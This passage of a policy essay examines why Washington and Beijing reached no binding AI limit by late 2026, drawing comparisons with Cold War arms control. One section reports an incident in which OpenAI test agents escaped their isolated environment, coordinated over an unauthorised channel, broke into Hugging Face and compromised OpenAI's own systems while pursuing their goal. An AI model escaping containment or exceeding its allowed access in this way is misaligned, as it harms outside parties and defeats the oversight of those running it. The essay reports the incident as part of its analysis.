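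Bessent's wording also left the scope of the understanding unclear. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing whom to shoot, but the second might not. The Chinese account was even vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

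Contacts between the two militaries were also growing. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. They were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but differences within the American administration had slowed it. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami.

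Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the test ban after meeting only once, two years earlier, so a lack of contact between leaders does little to explain why there was no AI limit.

### Why these steps were not arms control

Lonergan classes the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. They would not slow AI development in either country or change which was ahead, and they had no means of verification or enforcement. She still thinks they could be useful, because more communication might keep an accident or a misunderstanding from turning into a war. China also warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes.

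She was writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. The understanding reached there comes closer to a limit, because it describes something the two armed forces should not do. It could even have drawbacks for them. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. Requiring an officer to approve each decision will slow it down.

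But compliance with the understanding would be almost impossible to check. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered an attack for an hour or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds, and a human was involved in both cases. Liao worries about the second case, in which commanders under pressure come to rely on the computer. Bessent presented the understanding as unrelated to the competition over AI.

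The 1963 hotline is weak evidence that such measures lead to treaties. The test ban followed it within two months, but by then the test ban talks were nearly five years old and the West had a draft treaty ready. American and Chinese officials had no known draft of an AI limit to return to.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in AI's Cuban missile crisis?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI thought the test environment was well isolated, but the agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to achieve the goal OpenAI had set for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and one of its founders suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so capable. OpenAI then admitted responsibility and called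 the incident unprecedented, according to Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a newsletter article from the White Rabbit Report, gives the main figures from later investigations by OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and agents eventually also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

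Some people thought the reaction was overblown. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and that they simply followed a logical path to an outside server. He thinks reporters were too ready to repeat the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. This is a fair warning about tone, but it is hardly reassuring that the attack needed only a badly sealed test environment. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Reuters that his firm had seen similar results from its own agents without using the newest models. If he is right, the break-in was less extraordinary than OpenAI suggested, and similar ones could happen in many more places.

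Three American federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity did not immediately comment, according to Patria.cz. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory independent testing, compulsory incident reporting and international cooperation. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

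The break-in probably contributed to this change, although other warnings about AI came in the same weeks. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a natural response to such an event, much as the 1963 hotline was to the Cuban missile crisis. Neither event led directly to a limit.

The comparison with Cuba was already in the press that autumn. In *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, for Channel 4 News, Siobhan Kennedy (2026) judged that a truce between Washington and Beijing was never likely, because Trump wanted the race to accelerate.

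A more basic difference between the two crises is that in 1962 each government was threatening the other, and both leaders had to consider that nuclear war could start within days. In July 2026 an American company lost control of its own agents, which attacked another company. That gave Washington a good reason to regulate OpenAI but a much weaker one to negotiate with Beijing. A treaty would have been a more obvious response if a Chinese agent had shut down an American power station, or an American agent a Chinese one.

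Fear of AI was also vaguer than fear of nuclear war. People in 1962 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do to a city. Liao complained in November 2026 that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He expected deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

It is also too early to say that the break-in had no effect. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban nine months after the missile crisis, although they had old proposals to return to. Nine months after the break-in would be April 2027.

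### Companies that asked for limits

The people who built American nuclear weapons were among the strongest opponents of a test ban in the late 1950s and early 1960s, but in 2026 several of the people building the most advanced AI asked governments to restrain them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies, and eventually cooperation with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day, although Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had spoken out against a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

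Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also asked for a federal law that could block the training or release of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Charter 97 reports that he proposed a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trained a new leading model, so that testers could examine it. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

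These companies had commercial reasons to make such proposals. A law that slowed every laboratory would let Anthropic keep its place among them, and strict rules can be harder on small competitors. The delay was also partial, since Anthropic continued smaller experiments. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors were evidently not alarmed. Still, Amodei was asking for binding rules. He thought six weeks mattered because American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

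His argument involves two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. An American company that slows down alone may lose customers to other American companies, and Congress can fix that problem by law without China's help. Even a much slower American industry might have kept some of its lead over China, so the rivalry between the two countries does not fully explain why the United States had not passed such a law. But Amodei also thought that a complete halt was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The rivalry with China therefore limited how much restraint he would accept, even though he was one of its leading advocates.

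The American public seems to have favoured caution. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But people can want rules at home without wanting a treaty with China, and a preference that doesn't decide many votes puts little pressure on a president. The campaign against nuclear tests had a more tangible complaint, radioactive strontium in children's milk, and it still took nine years to get a treaty.

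A few members of Congress wanted much more than safety rules. VOA reported that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027". Her party did not control the White House or the negotiations with China.

### Trump's opposition and Beijing's suspicion

Trump gave two reasons for resisting controls, rivalry with China and a dislike of regulation. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything that might "stifle" it. The first reason fits the race explanation well, but the second would apply even if China had no AI industry.

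His administration did sometimes intervene. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Washington was therefore willing to hold back its own companies briefly during the race. But it could lift those restrictions whenever it liked, and a treaty would be harder to leave.

The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reads this as a rejection of a slowdown, but Guo didn't say in that statement how fast AI should develop. He was also answering an essay in which Amodei, besides asking for a slowdown, warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and said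 the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes Beijing's difficulty in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). She asks what Chinese cooperation on safety would look like while the United States is denying China computing power. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". This is some of the better evidence for the corrosive version of the race explanation, in which rivalry removes the conditions for an agreement. American advocates of caution had to show they were tough on China to be heard in Washington, and that toughness made their proposal look like containment to Beijing.

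But Chinese leaders did worry about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI partly as a danger to the Communist Party's own rule. That fear gives Beijing a strong reason to control AI inside China, but not necessarily a reason to let foreigners check how it does so.

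It is unclear how China would have answered an American offer to slow down together without the chip controls, because Washington never publicly made one.

### The autonomous weapons conference in Geneva

While Trump and Xi discussed human control in Shenzhen, diplomats at a conference in Geneva argued over whether to require it by law. Their subject was lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported this call. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules.

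The United States, Russia and Israel had already signalled their reluctance to accept binding rules, according to *Killer robots*, an NPR report carried by Alabama Public Radio. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, the delegates agreed to spend two years working on possible rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

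US–China rivalry does not explain this result well. It might account for the American position, since the Pentagon worries about fighting China. But Israel, an American ally, has no comparable rivalry with China, and Russia is China's partner. Neither NPR nor the Associated Press named China among the countries blocking progress. This doesn't prove that China wanted strong rules. In earlier rounds it supported banning some autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban might have covered almost none. China could also let Russia and the United States take the blame.

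The talks' rules made the problem worse. The diplomats met under a convention with 128 parties, and the Los Angeles Times explains that the parties decide by consensus, so one government can block all the others. The United States and China could have avoided that obstacle by making a treaty between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

The two meetings in the same week show how little the United States conceded in the Shenzhen understanding. Trump was willing to tell Xi that humans should remain involved in military decisions, but his diplomats in Geneva refused to start writing a related principle into law. The United States objected there to being legally bound, and better relations with China would not have removed that objection.

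Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, pointed out another difficulty, that a limit on autonomous weapons would be hard to check because they are easy to buy or build, even for criminals. Training the most powerful AI models still takes enormous data centres, so a limit on it would be easier to check. Geneva is therefore better evidence about military AI than about a limit on the largest training runs.

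### Appeals from the UN and Europe

On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to create a framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He wanted every country to take part. Governments had just missed his 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and he was to leave office at the end of December.

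A week later, Amodei's second essay prompted several EU ministers to call for an international agreement. Hungary's technology minister said governments had to act if the head of even one leading laboratory published such a warning, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. His French colleague rejected the idea that AI safety concerned only the regions that build the models. But Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

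Europe had few companies that built such models, so it had less to lose from a limit than the United States or China did. India was in a similar position when its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. Such appeals can keep an issue under discussion and make refusal more embarrassing, but they could not replace the agreement of the two governments whose companies would have to stop.

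### Had too little time passed?

Perhaps governments needed more time, and rivalry had little to do with the lack of an AI limit. Eighteen years passed between the first atomic bomb and the test ban, the first treaty to restrict the superpowers' weapons programmes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but nobody was testing there. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made most governments pay attention to AI, only in November 2022.

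| Technology | Appeared | First relevant limit the superpowers signed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1963 | 18 years |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1957 | 1972 | 15 years |
| SS-20 missile | 1976 | 1987 | 11 years |
| Satellites, which could carry bombs | 1957 | 1967 | 10 years |
| Missile defences around Moscow | By 1966 | 1972 | At least 6 years |
| ChatGPT and its successors | 2022 | None by December 2026 | 4 years so far |

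By this measure, a binding AI limit by the end of 2026 would have been surprising, even between friendlier countries. If anything, counting from 2022 overstates how long governments had, because the models of that year were not the ones most people wanted to limit. If we count from the break-in at Hugging Face, they had less than five months. The typical delay would also look longer if the table included weapons that the superpowers never limited.

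But time alone does not produce treaties. The years mattered in the Cold War because the Soviet Union caught up, satellites improved, and officials learned what they could check. For AI, engineers might need most of a decade to develop secure meters for chips and get them into wide use. This delay is the strongest support for the too-little-time explanation, because friendlier relations would shorten it only a little.

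It is a much weaker reason for not proposing a limit at all. The United States presented the Baruch Plan 11 months after the first atomic test. The plan failed, but it was a serious offer, made before anyone knew much about how to verify it. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly offered the other a binding limit on advanced AI. Patience also doesn't always help. According to the campaigner Max Tegmark, governments were in their fourteenth year of talks on autonomous weapons when they agreed in Geneva to continue for two more years.

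Delay may also do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. METR estimated in November, after examining Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If negotiators spent several years agreeing on a threshold, developers might be able to build a dangerous model well below it by the time the treaty took effect.

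The SALT I delegations took two and a half years to get from their first session to a signed treaty. By December 2026, slightly more time had passed since American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva, and they had not begun to negotiate a limit.
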